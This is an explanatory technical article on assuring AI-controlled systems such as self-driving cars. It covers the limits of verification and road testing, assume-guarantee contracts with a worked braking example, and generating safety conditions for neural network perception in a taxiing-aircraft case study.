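# Contracts, Partial Models and Trust Marking in the Assurance of AI-Controlled Systems

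## AI-controlled systems and what it means to assure them

An AI-controlled system is a physical or software system in which a trained component helps decide what the system does as it runs. Self-driving cars, drones and many robots are examples. The trained component is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with numerical settings called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does well on a set of examples. A *learned component* is any part whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote.

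Assuring a system means giving other people inspectable reasons to believe it is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades with flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that this practice rests on near-complete understanding: developers know how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and why they can be sure the finished product follows the design. Developers lack part of this understanding for a learned component, because nobody wrote the rule it follows and nobody can yet recover that rule from the weights in the detail that assurance needs.

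### The control loop

Nearly all of these systems run in a loop. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) take readings of the physical world. Software turns the readings into a model of the surroundings, which for a car means the road layout and the positions of other road users. Other software chooses an action and works out the commands for it, which actuators such as brakes, steering and motors carry out. The physical process responds and the loop starts again, often ten or more times a second.

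Learned components usually handle perception, the step that turns sensor readings into a model. A thermostat can measure temperature directly, but no sensor directly detects a cyclist, so a network has to infer the cyclist's presence from an image. A learned component can also handle planning, where it chooses a manoeuvre, such as moving into the gap between two cars, and conventional software carries it out. Or it can control the actuators directly. As an example of direct control, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite an emergency-braking controller trained by reinforcement learning in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Researchers proved safety properties of that controller's network combined with a model of the vehicle.

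Assurance depends heavily on where a network sits in the system. When a network only proposes actions, conventional software can check each proposal against the model of the surroundings and reject the unsafe ones. But if a network also builds that model, the check is only as good as the model, so a pedestrian missed by perception will be missing from the check too. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby regard perception as the harder half of the problem.

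### AI-controlled and AI-produced

An AI-controlled system differs from a system that an AI designed. If a language model writes the door logic for a lift and then plays no further part, the result is an ordinary program that engineers can examine, prove things about and reject. Its origin doesn't affect whether a proof holds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that if the proof fails, a tool can sometimes construct a counterexample and return it to the language model for another attempt. An AI-controlled system is harder to assure because the network remains part of the running system and keeps receiving inputs that nobody checked beforehand.

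The two cases share some tools. Zheng and colleagues want to use foundation models (large general-purpose networks, such as language models) to draft specifications, tests and code for AI-controlled systems. They also want an independent check on every draft whose correctness can be stated formally.

### Terms, with a lift as the example

A *trace* is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. For a lift, a trace lists where the cabin is, whether it is moving and whether the doors are open at each moment. A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens in any trace, for instance that the doors never open while the cabin is between floors. If they do so even once in one trace, the statement is false.

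A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system or part must do, and it is formal when it is written in a mathematical language that a tool can process. A requirement, by contrast, states what must be true in the world, such as that passengers must not fall into the lift shaft. *Validation* is the check that a requirement ensures safety, and it takes judgement because it depends on engineers' assumptions about the system's surroundings.

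*Verification* shows, by proof or exhaustive checking, that every trace allowed by the mathematical model of a design or program meets its specification. For the lift, it would cover every order in which people could press the buttons. *Testing* means running the system on chosen cases and observing what happens. Unlike a proof, it exercises the real doors and switches, but only in a finite number of runs.

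An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is safety. The lift's case might combine a proof about the door logic, test records for the switches and a maintenance plan with an argument that together these keep the doors shut. *Certification* is the formal acceptance of a system or part by an authority or an appointed body, such as the inspectorate that must approve the lift before the public uses it.

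### Why nobody verifies the whole system at once

Proving a lift's controller correct is realistic because the controller has few states and a switch detects whether the cabin is level with a floor. A self-driving car has many more states, and no simple sensor can detect everything its controller must respond to.

The most obvious problem is size. A single grey-scale camera frame of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10^24,000 different values, and a trace contains a long series of frames. Proof tools reason about whole sets of inputs rather than trying them one at a time. But a network is a highly non-linear function, so a proof about it becomes a non-linear optimisation problem over all the input dimensions, which is harder still when the network controls a physical process with non-linear dynamics of its own. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee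 for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) thought it unlikely that traditional methods, which already struggled with programs of several thousand lines, would scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons.

That limit has moved somewhat. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that verification tools handle realistic networks of the size used for control and perception, though the results hold only for specified sets of inputs and under stated modelling assumptions. They still consider it problematic to extend conventional verification to an entire foundation model, which is large, produces random outputs and can be given an open-ended range of tasks.

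Faster verification tools would not supply the missing specification. A tool needs a formula to prove, and nobody has one for "this image shows an obstacle". Rules about collisions refer to objects and distances, while the network receives pixels. Developers provide labelled examples instead, a practice summed up in a slogan that Bensalem and colleagues quote, "data is the new specification". They grant that it is fairly easy to specify a permitted error rate for an object detector, but a rate does not define which answers are right. Much of the work on proving properties of networks therefore concerns a substitute, *robustness*, the requirement that small changes to an input should not change the output abruptly. This has some value, since changes too slight for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer. But a robust network can still be wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby object that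 accurate perception is what needs assurance.

The environment is also open-ended. A proof covers only the situations in its model of the world, and others keep arising on real streets. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving Cruise car, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such a scene, and they add that difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as developers work through them.

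Perfecting each component separately is not enough, because a system can fail in the way its parts combine. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the March 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar data, it then classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, and alternated between the two for about a second. It next classified her as a bicycle, as unknown and, 1.2 seconds before impact, as a bicycle again. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her. Bloomfield and Rushby call this way of merging sensor data particularly poor and say that better methods are now in use, though nobody knows how to assure those either.

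### What test miles can show

Testing needs no formula for an obstacle and no model of the network. It runs into arithmetic instead. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far autonomous cars would have to drive to match human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a failure in any one mile, then R = 1 − F is the chance of a mile without one, and the chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is no worse than F, a developer must drive, without a single failure,

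n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles.

With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and C = 95%, this comes to about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to bound their rates.

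Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since come close to the lower of the two fatality figures, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. The evidence on injuries looks strong. Excluding motorways, the company reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for its human benchmark. This is the company's own analysis, but it has some outside support. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the research institute of the American motor insurers found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over an earlier 50 million miles.

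The crash data do not yet settle the matter for deaths. Clubic also reports that Waymo lacks the miles to separate fatal crashes from the rest in its statistics. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a regional news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another vehicle hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like count must include this one. A single death raises the requirement in Kalra and Paddock's calculation from 275 million to roughly 435 million miles. Waymo also accumulated its miles while carrying the public, so they could not have justified the decision to begin. Waymo presents the crash data as a retrospective check and says that it judges readiness through its safety case.

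Aviation sets a stricter target. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the operational life of all aircraft of one type, or no more than about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n. A billion hours of testing would take one aircraft around 115,000 years. At NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli had also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that testing could not feasibly demonstrate such reliability. They also examined whether repeated testing and repair would be faster. For one experimental program, they extrapolated that 23 faults would have to be removed and that finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

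Aircraft do meet the target, because their makers do not rely on tests alone. Suppose conventional assurance has already made everyone 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults. Under a statistical method called conservative Bayesian inference, n hours without a failure then support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. If the first year in service, with few aircraft flying, requires confidence over 100,000 hours, then 10,000 hours of testing is enough, and a first year without failures supports confidence in the next. The calculation depends on the prior confidence, which comes from understanding the system. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this confidence may not be justified for systems with learned components.

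### Reasoning about the parts

The remaining step is to argue from the parts to the whole. Engineers disagree about how much trust such an argument should place in the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby would place little in it and rely mainly on simpler, conventionally assured components that can override it. Others hold that suitable training, analysis and testing can justify some trust. Either way, someone has to write down what the rest of the system relies on the learned component for. The definition of an obstacle is still missing, but this confines the gap to one place, where a stated condition or error bound can stand in for the definition.

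Four methods help engineers assure AI-controlled systems. A *contract* pairs an assumption about a part's environment with a guarantee that applies whenever the assumption holds, and engineers use contracts to work out what each part must guarantee for the whole to be safe. A *partial model* states explicitly which parts or behaviours are undecided, so that engineers can check whether a property holds however those gaps are later filled. *Structural analysis* traces which variables, equations or claims depend on which, without numerical values, to find what a fault or a change in one place could affect. *Trust marking* separates the claims that someone has proved from those that the argument merely relies on, so that a reader can see what else must be true for the proof to count. *Containment Verification* (2026), which concerns software that limits the outside effects of an AI model, lists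 what its safety proof relies on. The proof does not rely on the AI model, its prompts or its training, but it does rely on the policy at the boundary, the definitions that link the abstract model to concrete events, the proof tool Dafny and its compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every real effect passes through the interface that the proof describes.

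## Assume-guarantee contracts and the rules for combining them

Because a contract states what a part assumes and what it guarantees, engineers can check each part on its own and then check that the contracts fit together.

An example is a vehicle that must stop for a stationary obstacle. It travels at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and its camera first captures the obstacle from more than 19 m away. A neural network estimates the distance from each camera frame, with an error of at most 2 m when visibility is good. A conventional controller commands full braking at the first estimate of 17 m or less and keeps the brakes on until the vehicle stops. The interval between frames plus the delay from a frame to the brakes taking hold is at most 0.5 s. On a dry road, the brakes then slow the vehicle by at least 5 m/s². These facts divide into three contracts.

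| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Visibility is good | For every frame that shows the obstacle, the estimate is within 2 m of the true distance |
| Controller and actuator | Estimates are within 2 m; the obstacle is stationary and in view from more than 19 m; speed is at most 10 m/s | The vehicle does not come within 10 m of the obstacle before the brakes take hold |
| Brakes and tyres | The road is dry; speed is at most 10 m/s when the brakes take hold | The vehicle stops within 10 m |

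The network is the only learned component here. Finding and justifying its 2 m bound is a separate task, and the contracts take the figure as given.

### Contracts as sets of traces

A trace here covers the surroundings as well as the part itself, so it includes the weather along with the estimates. A component M is then the set of traces it allows, and a contract C = (A, G) is a pair of such sets. A holds the traces on which the assumption is true, and G those on which the guarantee is true. According to Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, M satisfies C when

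M ∩ A ⊆ G.

On every trace of M where the assumption holds, the guarantee must also hold. On other traces, M may do anything. If the assumption excludes fog and the network's distance estimate is off by 8 m in fog, the network has not broken its contract, and the mistake lies with whoever relied on it in fog.

The same condition can be written as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of traces outside A. Engineers can therefore replace G with G ∪ ¬A without changing which components satisfy the contract. The result is the *saturated form*, which Benveniste and his co-authors call canonical. For the network, the saturated guarantee is "the estimates are within 2 m, or visibility is not good". If two guarantees differ only in the behavior they allow in fog, saturation turns both into the same set. The formulas below all use saturated contracts.

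An environment meets a contract when all its traces lie in A. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) calls a contract *consistent* if some component can satisfy it and *compatible* if some environment can meet it. Suppose a contract requires a vehicle to stop from 10 m/s within 10 m, in all conditions, without ever decelerating harder than 4 m/s². Stopping would take at least 12.5 m, so no vehicle can satisfy the contract and it is inconsistent. Incompatible contracts are harder to spot because they often arise only when engineers combine components.

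### Refinement and composition

A contract C = (A, G) *refines* C′ = (A′, G′) when

A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

A replacement part may only weaken the original's assumption, because it has to work everywhere the original was allowed to work, and may only strengthen the guarantee, because the rest of the system depends on what the original delivered. In the braking example, a network that is accurate within 1 m in both good visibility and light rain refines the original network. A network that is accurate within 1 m only at midday does not, even though it is more accurate than the original at that time.

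*Composition* gives the contract of two parts that run together. For contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) it is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂,
A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂.

The guarantee is an intersection because every trace of the combined system involves both parts and so has to meet both guarantees. The assumption begins with A₁ ∩ A₂ because the environment has to meet both parts' assumptions. It then adds every trace that breaks either guarantee. Such a trace cannot occur while the parts satisfy their contracts, so the environment does not need to prevent it.

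*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) traces this formula to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's principle. Under this principle, the two parts together must satisfy the combined contract, and each part, joined with the outside environment E, must be an acceptable environment for the other. The second requirement means that E ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂ and E ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁. So E must lie inside (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁) ∩ (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂), which equals the A above when the contracts are saturated.

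In the braking example, this removes the condition on the network's accuracy from the outside assumptions. Any trace with good visibility on which the obstacle and speed are as the controller requires belongs to A, whatever the error. If the error stays within 2 m, the trace lies in A₁ ∩ A₂. If the error is larger, the network has broken its guarantee, so the trace lies in ¬G₁. The network and controller together therefore need only good visibility and the conditions on obstacle and speed.

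Composition also preserves refinement, so if a new part's contract refines the old one, the new system's contract refines the old system's. This matters for learned components because developers retrain them often. A retrained network needs fresh evidence that it satisfies its contract, but the argument about the controller and brakes still holds.

Two further operations help during design. The *quotient* starts from a contract (A, G) for the whole system and a contract (A′, G′) for a part that already exists, and gives the contract of the missing part:

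(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)).

The missing part may rely on the system's assumption and the existing part's guarantee. It must deliver the system's guarantee and satisfy the existing part's assumption. *Merging* combines two contracts for the same part, such as one on accuracy from the perception team and one on delay from the team that chose the processor. Under the merged contract, the part must meet both guarantees when both assumptions hold.

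### The basic rule and the braking derivation

The simplest rule for two parts, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) presents it, concerns a safety property P:

If M₁ satisfies P under the assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

This holds because any trace of the combined system is a trace of M₂, so it lies in A. It is also a trace of M₁, and every trace of M₁ that lies in A also lies in P. In symbols, M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P.

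*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for communicating programs, the rule also works in the other direction, so whenever the combination satisfies P, some suitable A exists. The proof takes A to be M₂ itself, which doesn't help in practice because checking M₁ against the whole of M₂ is the work the rule is supposed to avoid. The rule saves work when A is much simpler than M₂, as "within 2 m" is much simpler than a neural network. For ordinary software the saving can be large. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) used a rule of this kind to obtain a proof semi-automatically for an industrial protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB. By their account, the protocol was beyond every existing automatic method of the same type.

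Applying the rule twice shows that the vehicle stops in time. Let d be the true distance when a frame is captured, and let e be the network's estimate of d from that frame.

1. The first frame that shows the obstacle has d > 19. The error is at most 2 m, so e > 17 and the controller does not brake yet.
2. Consider the last frame before the one that triggers braking. Its estimate was also above 17, and e ≤ d + 2, so d > 15.
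3. The brakes take hold at most 0.5 s after that frame. The vehicle covers at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 m in this time, so the obstacle is still more than 10 m away.
4. From speed v, a vehicle that decelerates at a needs v²/(2a) to stop, which here is at most 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. The vehicle therefore stops before it reaches the obstacle.

If the controller never brakes, then d > 15 in every frame, and the vehicle cannot have come within 10 m between frames. The network's contract supplies the error bound used in the first two steps. The contracts for the controller and actuator supply the third step, and the contract for the brakes supplies the fourth.

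With these figures, the vehicle stops almost touching the obstacle in the worst case, so a designer who wants a 1 m gap would raise the threshold to 18 m and require the obstacle to be first seen from more than 20 m away.

Five assumptions about the outside world remain:

- visibility is good;
- the obstacle is stationary;
- nothing hides the obstacle from the camera until it is within 19 m;
- the vehicle is travelling at no more than 10 m/s;
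- the road is dry.

A design team could remove the speed assumption by adding a speed limiter with its own contract. The other four assumptions concern the street, and no part of the vehicle can guarantee them.

The list is complete only relative to the model behind it. A steep downhill road increases stopping distance even when dry, so the figure of 5 m/s² depends on an unstated limit on slope. Tools can help find such gaps. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, studied a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker raises an alarm if their results differ. He used a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours, to look for a run in which the pair delivered a wrong result without an alarm. Each time it found one, he added an assumption that ruled it out and searched again.

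He ended with four assumptions. He had expected the assumption that two faulty processors never produce the same wrong answer. He was more interested in the assumption that two healthy processors never receive different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result. He could drop that assumption once the processors also sent their inputs to the checker. However, the search covers only what the model contains, so a model without slopes would never produce a counterexample involving a downhill slope.

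### When each part relies on the other

In the braking example, the brakes rely on the controller and the controller relies on the network, but not the reverse. In control loops, components often rely on each other. Suppose motion blur makes the network inaccurate above 10 m/s, while a speed controller keeps the vehicle below 10 m/s only if it receives accurate estimates. Each component then assumes what the other guarantees, and the basic rule cannot be applied because neither guarantee can be established first.

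The circular rule says that if M₁ guarantees P assuming Q, and M₂ guarantees Q assuming P, then together they guarantee both. Rushby adds that this holds "under various technical conditions", and a delay of one step is a common way to meet them. Number the steps of a run 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suppose that:

- P holds at step n if Q held at every step before n;
- Q holds at step n if P held at every step before n.

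No assumption can have failed before step 0, so both properties hold there. If both hold up to step n − 1, both hold at step n, so by induction they hold at every step. The argument works for safety properties because any violation of one has a first step. If either property were violated, both would have held until the first violation, so each part would have had to keep its guarantee at that step, which is a contradiction.

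The delay is essential. Suppose two components each copy the other's value, and P and Q are the properties that the first and second component's values, respectively, are always 0. If each component copies the other's previous value and both start at 0, they stay at 0. But if they copy each other's current value, both values can be 1 from the start, even though each component is copying correctly. In the blur example, the delay comes from the hardware, because an estimate can affect the vehicle's speed only after the frame on which it is based.

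*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer controller with the delay built in. A planner reads the system's state at fixed intervals and sends a target, which stays constant until the next reading, to a faster controller that steers towards it. Each target depends only on the reading at the start of its interval, so neither layer needs the other's output at the same instant, and correctness follows by induction over the intervals.

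Engineers still have to find contracts that fit each other around the loop. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) gives an iterative procedure for doing this with two coupled subsystems. It computes the largest disturbance that one subsystem can tolerate and turns it into a requirement on the other. It then computes what the other can tolerate under that extra requirement, and alternates between the two until nothing changes. The paper proves that the resulting contracts are correct if the procedure stops.

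The circular rule fails for *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, two driverless cars are at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each guarantees that it will eventually cross, assuming that the other does, and each waits for the other to go first. If both wait forever, neither assumption comes true, so both cars satisfy their contracts. The circular rule would still conclude that both cross. Induction cannot prove the rule here, because no finite stretch of waiting violates "eventually", so there is no first step at which either car has failed. Adding a delay between the cars does not help either.

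The usual remedy is to remove the circular dependence. If one car has priority and crosses without assuming anything about the other, it follows from the basic rule that the other crosses too. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) gives a short history of more general rules. Amir Pnueli used induction along an ordering that cannot descend forever, Eugene Stark gave a rule for liveness properties that avoids circular dependence, and Kenneth McMillan gave one that permits circular reasoning.

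Takayama and colleagues treat the two kinds of property differently for a related reason. Their fast controller keeps the system in its safe region whatever the planner commands. Reaching the goal requires both layers to work correctly, and the planner must wait long enough between targets for the controller to settle. This arrangement is appealing when a learned component does the planning, because a bad plan can slow or stop progress toward the goal without making the system unsafe.

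### From program proofs to design tools

Contracts began with programs that execute one instruction after another. In the 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare described a piece of code by a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards if the precondition was met. These conditions are not enough when several programs run at once, because one can change data that another is using. In the early 1980s Cliff Jones therefore added a *rely* condition on what other programs may change and a *guarantee* on what the program itself may change. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy developed a similar method for safety properties of distributed systems. Pnueli then expressed such pairs in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits Pnueli with originating assume-guarantee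 reasoning, while Rushby credits Jones.

The theory of Benveniste and his co-authors came out of a European project called SPEEDS and addressed a problem in the car and aircraft industries. Manufacturers had come to buy whole subsystems from suppliers, and they found mistakes late, when they put the subsystems together. *Contracts for System Design* reproduces a 2008 industry survey in which 63% of integration and testing tasks in the automotive sector ran late. Because the theory defines contracts over sets of runs, the same operations cover software, timing and physical motion, and a manufacturer and its suppliers can divide responsibility precisely.

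Software now carries out many of these operations. Pacti (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) computes compositions, quotients and mergers, and checks refinement. Applying the formulas directly soon produces unreadable results, because each operation yields a longer expression than those it started from. Pacti therefore requires assumptions to mention only a part's inputs, and guarantees to mention only its inputs and outputs. After a composition, it eliminates the internal variables and returns a somewhat looser contract that is still valid.

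In the braking example, the estimate e is internal to the system. Eliminating e from e > 17 and e ≤ d + 2 leaves d > 15, which is the same step as in the hand derivation.

Pacti has limits that matter for control loops. If two parts feed each other's inputs and both assumptions depend on those inputs, Pacti does not compose them, so it does not apply the circular rule. In *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024), its constraints were still linear inequalities. The stopping distance v²/(2a) is not linear in v, so a designer would have to use the worst-case 10 m or a linear bound. Incer and his co-authors say that earlier tools, such as OCRA and AGREE, can verify a design level by level but help little in computing the contract of a system or of a missing part. But OCRA accepts richer statements than Pacti, including temporal logic over continuous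 quantities such as speed.

### Vacuous contracts

A contract is *vacuous* when its assumption can never hold. If A is empty, so is M ∩ A, and every component satisfies the contract whatever the guarantee is. For example, a supplier could correctly prove that a network is accurate to a millimetre on the assumption that the road is both wet and dry, but the proof would be worthless.

Few people write an assumption that no environment can satisfy on purpose, but composition can create one. Suppose a night-vision network assumes that the headlights are off, and the lighting unit guarantees that they are on. Each contract makes sense alone, but when they are combined, no environment can keep the network's assumption from failing. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone call such parts incompatible. The composition formula alone does not reveal this, because the assumption it produces still contains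 traces with the headlights off. Once engineers treat the headlights as an internal variable, the assumption may keep only outside conditions that are sufficient whether the headlights are on or off. No such conditions exist, so the assumption is empty.

Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, guard against this by treating each assumption as an obligation on the environment. When engineers split a system's contract among its parts, their method generates two kinds of check:

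- the parts' contracts together must imply the system's contract;
- for each part, the system's assumption and the other parts' contracts must imply that part's assumption.

A part with an impossible assumption fails its check unless the system's assumption or the other contracts are contradictory. Cimatti and Tonetta used their tool OCRA to try the method on an aircraft wheel-braking system with two redundant control units. The system must respond to the pedal within 10 time units if both pedal signals agree and at most one fault occurs. Using OCRA, they found inaccuracies in an earlier published version of the same contracts, which had left out details of how the parts' contracts supported the system's.

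A tool can only check whether an assumption is possible in the model. If a network's contract assumes noise-free camera frames, a solver will construct a trace with such frames, although no real camera produces them. It will also construct a trace that meets a definition of "good visibility" so strict that it fits only a few clear afternoons a year. To detect such assumptions, engineers have to compare them with recordings from the places where the vehicle will drive and measure how often they hold.

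## Working out what a neural network must guarantee

The braking contracts assumed that the network's error was at most 2 m. Designers rarely start with such a bound, and many never write one down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on computers that control physical processes, found that safety guarantees seldom come with an explicit assumption about perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even for systems that commonly use them.

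A designer can look for the missing figure either in the network, by finding out what it does reliably, or in the rest of the system, by working out how wrong the network can be before something unsafe happens.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, start from the network. They group training examples that lie close together and share a label, and treat each group as a region with a centre and a radius. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives every input in a region the same label as the centre. The proved regions together form the network's contract.

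They tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its 45 small networks takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and chooses one of five steering advisories. From about 2.7 million inputs with known answers, they obtained 177 regions of inputs with proved guarantees. In 125 of these regions the network never gives a wrong answer, and in the other 52 it never gives specific wrong answers.

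Connecting such regions to the safety of a whole vehicle is harder. The 2018 paper also describes a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The braking system's contract applies whenever the network outputs "red", but the region contracts cover only images close to the training examples. The proof does not cover a red light seen from an unfamiliar angle, so the paper proposes run-time guards to catch such inputs. The method also does not show the designer which of the network's mistakes would matter.

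### Starting from the system instead

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues remove the network and the camera, keep the controller and the vehicle, and compute the weakest condition on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. The weakest condition excludes nothing harmless, so the system is safe if and only if the network meets it.

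For the braking example, we can work out the condition by hand by removing the network and letting the distance estimates take any value. As derived earlier, the vehicle stops in time if every frame before the one that triggers braking was captured at more than 15 m. A collision is therefore possible only if a frame captured at 15 m or less produces an estimate above 17 m and no earlier frame has triggered braking. The weakest condition that rules this out is that the network gives at least one estimate of 17 m or less no later than the first frame captured at 15 m or less.

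This is much less than the original contract required. An estimate 8 m too high does no harm at 40 m, and one that is too low never causes a collision with the obstacle. The 2 m limit matters only for overestimates at around 15 m, so testing should concentrate there. But the condition covers only the property the designer started from. A network that always outputs zero metres meets the condition, because the vehicle brakes at once and never reaches the obstacle. If the vehicle must also reach a destination, the designer has to state that as a separate property.

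### The algorithm

Larger systems need an automatic procedure. Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Howard Barringer published one, with seven steps, for ordinary software in 2002, and Păsăreanu and her colleagues apply it to systems with neural networks.

1. Model the controller and the vehicle as *labelled transition systems*. Each is a finite set of states joined by arrows, and each arrow carries the name of an action, such as "turn left". When two systems run together, they perform shared actions at the same time and other actions independently.
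2. Leave the network's outputs free, so that the controller can receive any estimate in any situation.
3. Add an error state, and direct every violation of the safety property to it.
4. Hide all actions except those at the interface with the network. The interface consists of the estimates and, optionally, the true states of the vehicle.
5. Make the model deterministic, so that each sequence of visible actions leads to one state. After the hiding step, the same sequence may lead to several states. If one of them is the error state, the whole sequence counts as an error, because it does not guarantee safety.
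6. Send every sequence that the controller and vehicle can never produce to a harmless extra state, so that the result places no restriction on it.
7. Delete the error state and all arrows into it.

What remains is an *assumption automaton*, which accepts exactly the sequences that cannot lead to a violation. Write M₁ for the controller and vehicle, P for the safety property and A for the automaton. When the interface includes everything that M₁ shares with its surroundings, any component M₂ satisfies

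M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P if and only if M₂ satisfies A.

M₁ satisfies P under A by construction, so the basic assume-guarantee rule only requires a further demonstration that the network and camera satisfy A.

### The taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and her colleagues tested the method on an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. A conventional controller steers using these two numbers. Two safety properties require the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and to keep its heading within 35 degrees of it.

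The algorithm needs a finite model, so the researchers divided both quantities into intervals. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is in the centre zone when it is within 2.7 m of the line, and otherwise in the left or right zone. It points straight when its heading is within about 11.7 degrees, and otherwise left or right. This gives the network nine possible outputs. The controller can command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right.

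In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu recommends first analysing a learning-enabled system as if its perception were perfect, to find faults in the controller and the vehicle model. The system that uses TaxiNet passed this check. The researchers then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and generated the assumption.

Suppose the aircraft is in the right zone and pointing right. If it goes straight it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right it exceeds the permitted angle, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates:

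- right zone, pointing right (the truth);
- right zone, pointing straight;
- centre zone, pointing right.

The network may give any of these three answers, and the other six are unsafe. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, all nine are safe, because no single command can cause a violation from there. Păsăreanu and her colleagues extract such *local specifications* automatically from the version of the assumption that includes the true states. They prove that if a network and camera satisfy every local specification, they also satisfy the assumption.

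They then repeated the generation with finer position zones, using only the estimates as the interface.

| Position zones | Possible network outputs | States in controller and vehicle model | States in assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption always has two fewer states than the network has outputs. This matches the number of combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model, where it is never in the leftmost zone pointing right or in the rightmost zone pointing left. The size of the network makes no difference, because the network is not in the model. A finer division or a more complicated vehicle does require more computation, and Păsăreanu and her colleagues acknowledge that the number of states could become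 unmanageable.

### Testing and proving the condition

The simplest use of the condition is in testing. A tester takes an image with a known true position, runs the network and checks whether the output is among the safe ones. This is more lenient than an ordinary accuracy test because it allows errors that don't affect safety. Păsăreanu and her colleagues suggest relaxing the training objective in the same way, but leave this for future work.

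A full proof that the network and camera satisfy the assumption is considered infeasible, because nobody can model the camera and every lighting condition precisely. A proof over a bounded set of inputs is more realistic. When the true position for an image is known, the local specification becomes a list of safe outputs. A verifier can then try to prove that the network's output stays on the list for every image that differs from the original by at most a small amount in each pixel.

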